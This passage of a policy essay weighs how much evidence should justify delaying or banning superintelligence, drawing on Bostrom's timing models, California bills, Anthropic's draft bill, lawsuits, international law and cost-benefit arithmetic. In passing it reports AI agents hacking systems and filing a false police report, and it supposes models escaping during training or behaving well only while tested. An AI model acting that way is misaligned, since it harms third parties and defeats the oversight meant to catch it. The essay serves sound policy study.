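Another reader found a disturbing implication in one of Bostrom's footnotes, where x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, more than the 40 years people have now. Under the simple model, it would therefore be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. The reader added that such a launch would be better for future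 generations than Bostrom's gamble, because the survivors could have descendants, whereas the gamble has a 97 per cent chance of leaving nobody.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only the conditions under which average life expectancy rises, and that this does not make the risk acceptable. He also thought deliberately killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that equal chances can still lead to very unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to reject the killing, but the formula includes none of them. Anyone who used the 97 per cent figure to justify a launch would have to explain why imposing the gamble on everyone was permissible.

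Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, and he claims only that a person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible view, not that it is correct. He advises readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or become a permanent ban. One reader who commented on the paper expected people to quote it in favour of speed anyway. Häggström calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown the paper's conclusions.

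### How much the choice of lives matters

Critics and defenders of the paper also disagree about whether ordinary people share its focus on the living. One defender cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. A critic pointed to nuclear waste rules that protect people for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on current citizens. This evidence suggests most people give future generations some weight, but much less than they give themselves.

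Giving even a little weight to future generations makes a large difference to how long people would wait. One reader recalculated the case in which a 20 per cent risk of extinction falls by a tenth each year and the best wait is eight months. If people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations, they would wait 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

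Giving future people full weight changes the result much more. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a billion years. Waiting a year then costs only a billionth of the future, so it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about one in 100 million. With safety research still reducing the risk by a tenth each year, the best waits are:

| Starting risk | Counting people now alive | Counting a billion years of future people |
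|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 132 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 160 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 169 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 175 years |

The longer waits assume that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction and superintelligence would eliminate them, the best wait for a 20 per cent starting risk would fall from 160 years to 29.

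Without those other dangers, raising the starting risk from 1 to 99 per cent lengthens the best wait by 16 years if only living people count and by 43 years if future people count too. Counting future people as well as living ones lengthens it by more than 130 years in every row. Two governments that agree exactly on the probability of catastrophe could therefore still differ by more than a century on when to launch.

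## Stopping a model or stopping development: how much proof is needed

In his timing models, Bostrom assumes that somebody can decide when to launch superintelligence. In the United States, no official clearly has the power to delay it. Since 2024, legislators, AI companies and campaigners have proposed several ways to give that power to a regulator or a judge. The proposals differ widely in how much harm is enough to stop a model, and in how likely or imminent that harm must be.

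### California's test of "unreasonable risk"

In 2024 California's legislature passed *SB 1047*, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a powerful model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from acts that would be serious crimes if a person committed them. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, and it required reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law. Developers would not have had to prove that their models were safe.

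An unreasonable risk has no fixed probability. American judges often explain the idea with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, under which a person is careless for leaving out a precaution if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose a filter costs $10 million and would eliminate the risk. If the harm is $500 million of damage, leaving out the filter is careless when the probability is above 2 per cent. If the harm is ten million deaths, valued at $10 million each, leaving it out is careless when the probability is above one in 10 million. SB 1047 would therefore have brought a rough cost-benefit analysis into court, and somebody would still have had to estimate the probability. Enforcement would have been narrower than the duty. The state attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public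 safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that it covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them for anything dangerous. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as harmful, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and on an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

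His complaint about size is fair, but the veto left both small and large models without the bill's safeguards. His demand for evidence is harder to assess because he did not say how much would be enough. Tests of what models can do, and trends in the results, would fit his wording. Proof that a model would cause mass casualties would not be available until a catastrophe had happened, and he said California could not wait for that. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis. According to a later analysis for a California State Assembly committee, waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the danger if capabilities improved suddenly.

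### From "material" to "imminent" risk

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

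"Foreseeable and material" is a fairly low standard, but a risk that meets it does not stop a model. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing such risks, and the state can fine it for breaking that plan. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice. The law puts an incident that would kill 51 people in the same category as one that would kill everyone.

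Anthropic used similar numbers, but a much stricter test, in a draft federal bill it circulated in Congress in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that the government would have to persuade a judge in Washington.

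Requiring a risk to be imminent could exclude some of the worst dangers. Suppose tests show that a model could help a novice make a pandemic virus, and analysts estimate a one in 100 chance of such an attack in the next year, with a million deaths if it happens. That is 10,000 expected deaths, enough to make almost any safeguard worthwhile under Hand's formula. But if nobody is known to be planning an attack, a judge might not consider the risk imminent. A model that behaved well until it could resist control would be even harder to stop, because the clearest evidence would appear too late to use.

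Judges could read "imminent" more broadly. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an endangerment can be imminent if the threat exists now, even though the harm may come later. On that reading, a model that could already help someone make a virus might qualify. The draft's strict standard of proof also has a reasonable purpose, because blocking a product can ruin a company, and a strict standard makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike.

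Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates reacted angrily and the company said it would revise the draft. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. That could happen if the bill displaced broader state laws and left the government with only the narrow power to act against imminent risks.

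In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators who work inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Acting during training matters because a model could escape before its developer releases it. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, even if nobody had proved that the model was dangerous.

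### The San Francisco lawsuit

Four non-profit groups asked for much more on 12 November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), they want a judge to prohibit the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously researching more capable AI.

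Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on two kinds of evidence. It lists incidents, starting with the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In other incidents, AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

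The incidents are the stronger evidence because they show that agents can get past safeguards and break into other computers, which are steps towards a larger disaster. The executives' estimates are opinions, and Amodei's covers more than extinction, but they are still useful against companies that might otherwise call the danger imaginary. Hetzscholdt objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of AI models as if it meant nobody could control them. Engineers do not understand everything about aircraft either, but they can test them and limit their use.

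California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, among them deploying systems that hack other people's computers, building systems that can improve themselves and developing superintelligence. Hacking is the easiest of these to fit under existing law. For superintelligence, the plaintiffs depend much more on their claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public health or the use of property.

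A practice can also be unfair without breaking another law. Under one widely used test, which a California appeals court stated in *Motors, Inc. v. Times Mirror Co.* (1980), the judge weighs "the utility of the defendant's conduct against the gravity of the harm". Other California judges have used stricter tests, such as asking whether the practice violates a policy found in a particular statute. In public nuisance cases, courts similarly weigh harm against social usefulness.

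On the utility side, the judge would count only the benefits of better models, including medical discoveries that nobody can yet describe, because the companies could keep selling their existing ones. On the harm side, the incidents so far are real but limited, while extinction is extremely grave but uncertain. The test has no rule for discounting a harm by its probability. A judge who did so would need an estimate like those from the surveys, and one who refused could let the worst imaginable harm decide the case.

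*San Diego Gas & Electric Co. v. Superior Court* (1996), an earlier nuisance case, suggests how a California court might avoid that choice. A family argued that magnetic fields from power lines endangered their health. The state's supreme court rejected the nuisance claim because the family would have had to show that reasonable people saw a substantial danger, and the state utilities regulator had already found too little evidence of one. No regulator has made such a finding about advanced AI, so the plaintiffs in an AI case avoid that obstacle but also lack an official assessment in their favour.

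The groups must also show that they lost money or property. They claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so standing may be less of an obstacle than it was for Walter Wagner in the collider case. A judge could still decline to decide the case on the ground that freezing an industry is a matter for the legislature. By 13 November, the day after the groups filed the suit, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

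Two other sets of cases involve narrower demands. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards. The request was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued the company in October over harm to users. They want a judge to bar it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

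| Measure | Harm | What someone would have to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Unreasonable risk | No release |
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and material risk | The company must plan for the risk but may release the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The same numbers, from three listed causes | Foreseeable and imminent risk | The government may block the model through a court |
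| Amodei's plan | Danger from training a frontier model | Risk assessments and outside tests would provide evidence | The government may block training |
| San Francisco suit | Harm to public health and property, up to extinction | An unlawful practice, or harm that outweighs utility | No models beyond the November 2026 level |
| Eight states' suits | Harm to users and loss of control | The company must ensure that its models are aligned | Otherwise, no self-improving models |

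More severe restrictions do not always require more proof. Anthropic's draft requires the most proof to block a single model, while the San Francisco plaintiffs want to freeze a whole industry under a test with no minimum probability.

### Does international law already require states to act?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. This is strong precaution, because the ban stays in place until there is evidence of safety. It does not require zero risk, but a minority of worried scientists might prevent a consensus for decades.

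Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument has three main steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it now extends beyond the environment to any existential risk.
2. Experts disagree about the probability of extinction from AI, but generally agree that it is above zero. Since the harm would be irreversible, uncertainty cannot excuse inaction.
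3. Human rights law requires states to protect life, so they must regulate AI even without proof of the danger.

The first step is contested, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether precaution was part of general international law. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea saw only a trend toward making it part of that law. But the tribunal also said that a state fails in its duty of care if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" from seabed mining. Applied to AI, that reasoning would support a duty to investigate and take reasonable precautions.

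A probability above zero is far too weak a basis for the second step. Physicists' calculations could be mistaken, so nobody can assign exactly zero to a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider either. Druzin and colleagues strengthen their case with surveys, but treat two of them as one. In one survey, over a third of language researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The figure of 10 per cent or more for extinction comes from the other survey.

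The third step has better support. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. Under the ruling, states have to regulate dangerous activities, including private ones, before anyone dies. But the Turkish authorities knew of a real and immediate risk to people living beside the tip, and the danger of methane exploding was well known. The German collider ruling is closer to the AI case, and it held that the right to life obliges the state to act only when a warning is substantiated.

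Sunstein's work only partly supports this argument. He recommends strong protection against AI as good policy, not as a legal duty, and his case depends on a comparison with what people would lose. His objection to strong precaution also applies to the right to life. If a ban would also lead to deaths, a government's duty to protect life would count both for and against it.

Druzin and colleagues can answer that the duty they propose is a duty to regulate, which leaves governments free to choose how. Such a duty survives Sunstein's objection because a state could meet it with testing, security rules or a short delay, but for the same reason it cannot settle whether a government should ban superintelligence. The behaviour of states also poses a problem for the argument. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not specifically address existential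 risk, as Druzin and colleagues point out. If governments believed they already had a duty to prevent extinction by AI, that treaty would have been an obvious place to mention it.

### Would a European ban be proportionate?

Suppose the EU prohibited anyone from building superintelligence on its territory. Preventing extinction is a legitimate aim, but the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a ban on European development alone would barely reduce the danger. EU judges do not require a measure to solve the whole problem, as the Pfizer case shows, but it must pursue its aim consistently. A law that stopped European laboratories but let people in Europe buy superintelligent services from abroad would be hard to defend. A ban that also covered sales would be more suitable, because losing the European market would reduce foreign companies' profits from the technology.

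A developer would then argue that evaluations or staged release, in which a few users get access first, would be less restrictive. The ban would fail the necessity step if either protected people equally well, as it probably would for most products. But staged release doesn't help if a system escapes during training, and a superintelligent system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The July incident at OpenAI happened during an evaluation. These are strong reasons to think that testing would protect people less well than never building a superintelligent system, but weaker reasons to ban less capable models, which researchers can study and switch off.

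There is no accepted measure of superintelligence, so a workable ban would need a substitute such as a limit on computing power. A high limit might miss an efficient but dangerous system, but lowering it would stop harmless research. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047's reliance on model size. A wider ban would also make it easier for a developer to propose a milder alternative.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects interests on both sides of a decision to stop an AI model or its development. Under Article 13, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, while Article 2 protects the right to life. Article 52 allows the EU to limit rights by law if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact.

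An objection based on business freedom would be weaker than one based on scientific freedom. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the European Court of Justice held that public authorities may limit business freedom in many ways for the public interest. The Charter protects scientific freedom in firmer wording, and the Court examines serious interference with some fundamental rights more strictly than ordinary economic regulation, as it did when it struck down a law on storing phone records in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). But the Charter also bans one scientific project, the reproductive cloning of human beings. Like that ban, a ban on a single kind of AI system would leave most research untouched. A limit on computing power low enough to stop universities from studying ordinary models would be much harder to justify.

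Alexy's formula leads to the same conclusion. If the evidence of danger is plausible and the interests on both sides are equally important in general, a ban fails if it counts as a serious restriction. If it is narrow enough to count as a moderate one, the legislature may choose whether to impose it. A narrow ban that included sales would therefore have a reasonable chance in court, provided that the EU could support each step in its account of the danger.

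### What a ban would cost

An American agency would start with the benefits lost under a ban. If superintelligence prevented a million of the roughly three million American deaths each year, the benefit would be worth $10 trillion a year at $10 million per life. A five-year delay would then mean five million more deaths, or about 1.5 per cent of the population. The delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points. A 90-day wait, the upper end of Amodei's proposal, would need to lower that chance by only about 0.07 points.

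A permanent ban would have to prevent a much larger risk. With a 3 per cent discount rate, saving a million lives every year for ever counts as saving about 33 million lives now. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills all 340 million Americans at once, the ban passes when

340 × p > 33 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 9 per cent. At a 7 per cent discount rate, the limit falls to about 4 per cent. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are between 5 and 10 per cent, so reasonable officials could disagree about a permanent ban. They would have much less reason to disagree about a 90-day wait, if they believed that developers would use the time well.

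The possibility of learning more also favours a temporary ban over a permanent one. A government can lift a ban on superintelligence if research shows that the technology is safe, but nobody can reverse extinction. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value". But the deaths of people waiting for a cure are irreversible too, so waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the danger fast enough, as in Bostrom's timing model.

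The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Industries can keep an old, safe technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will happen. If it does, some industries can switch back, but others have become too dependent on the new technology and continue to suffer damage.

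Society learns as time passes without a disaster. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After t years without one, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.1 × 0.8ᵗ / (0.1 × 0.8ᵗ + 0.9)

This falls to 3.5 per cent after five years and 1.2 per cent after ten. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as people become more confident in it. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A tax at the same rate for every industry helps but is generally not enough, since some industries would suffer more damage than others.

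Surprisingly, faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the damage it could do is large and proportional to its productivity. Delaying a better technology means forgoing more benefits, but a disaster involving that technology also does more harm. People who argue that AI is too valuable to delay therefore need to show that its dangers do not grow with its abilities.

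Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits the gradual use of AI in hospitals, banks and power grids better than it fits a ban on superintelligence. In the model, an industry can protect itself by keeping the old technology, but a superintelligent system that escaped could harm people who had never used it. The disaster in the model also leaves a society that can respond, whereas extinction would not. Ten years without a disaster under a ban would reveal little about a system that nobody had built. Governments would have to learn from safety research and experiments on weaker AI systems during the ban, and a ban that stopped those experiments would lose much of its option value.

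### The case against a ban

The best argument against stopping development is that cautious countries would stop and others would continue. According to Claims Journal, the Trump administration has avoided large-scale AI regulation partly because it fears losing ground to China. The argument matters even to people who don't care which country leads, because a ban could increase the chance of extinction if the developers who obey it are more careful than those who ignore it.

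Suppose a country's own developers have an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, with a 5 per cent risk of extinction if they do. A less careful rival has the other 20 per cent, with a 15 per cent risk. The total risk is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

If the country bans its own developers, the risk becomes 15 per cent multiplied by the chance that the rival builds superintelligence anyway. The ban helps only if that chance is below about 47 per cent. A treaty that cut that chance to 10 per cent would lower the total risk to 1.5 per cent. If only one country imposed a ban and its rival was certain to build superintelligence, the risk would be 15 per cent, more than double the risk without a ban.

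Delay can create danger in other ways. If chips became twice as powerful for the same price every two years, a developer could buy 32 times as much computing power after a ten-year ban. When the ban ended or collapsed, AI might improve suddenly, leaving less time to notice problems than steady progress would. A ban might also push research into secret programmes, as Bostrom warned. Other threats, such as pandemics, would continue in the meantime.

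Enforcement would become more intrusive over time. Inspectors could start with the largest data centres, which are easy to find. As researchers discovered more efficient methods, smaller groups of computers would be enough to break the ban, and governments would have to watch more people or restrict what scientists could publish. A government with that much control over computing could abuse it. Opponents can add that no AI incident so far has come close to killing millions of people, so the ban would be certain to impose costs, while the last steps of the disaster it is meant to prevent remain speculative.

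These arguments are strong against a permanent ban by one country, but much weaker against a temporary agreement among the main AI powers. The argument about rivals also depends on a country's own developers being safer. The incidents in the San Francisco complaint involved American companies, which is a reason to doubt that this is true of the United States. If both sides carried a 15 per cent risk, even a ban by one country would help unless the rival was then certain to succeed. Every government can make the same argument about its rivals, so if all of them accepted it, none would ever stop, however dangerous the technology became.

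A conditional ban would answer part of the objection. Each country could agree to stop only while inspectors confirmed that the others had stopped. The agreement could also cover large purchases of chips, which would limit the sudden jump when the ban ended. Inspectors would need to catch a secret programme before it succeeded, which would be easier while building the most advanced AI still required enormous data centres.
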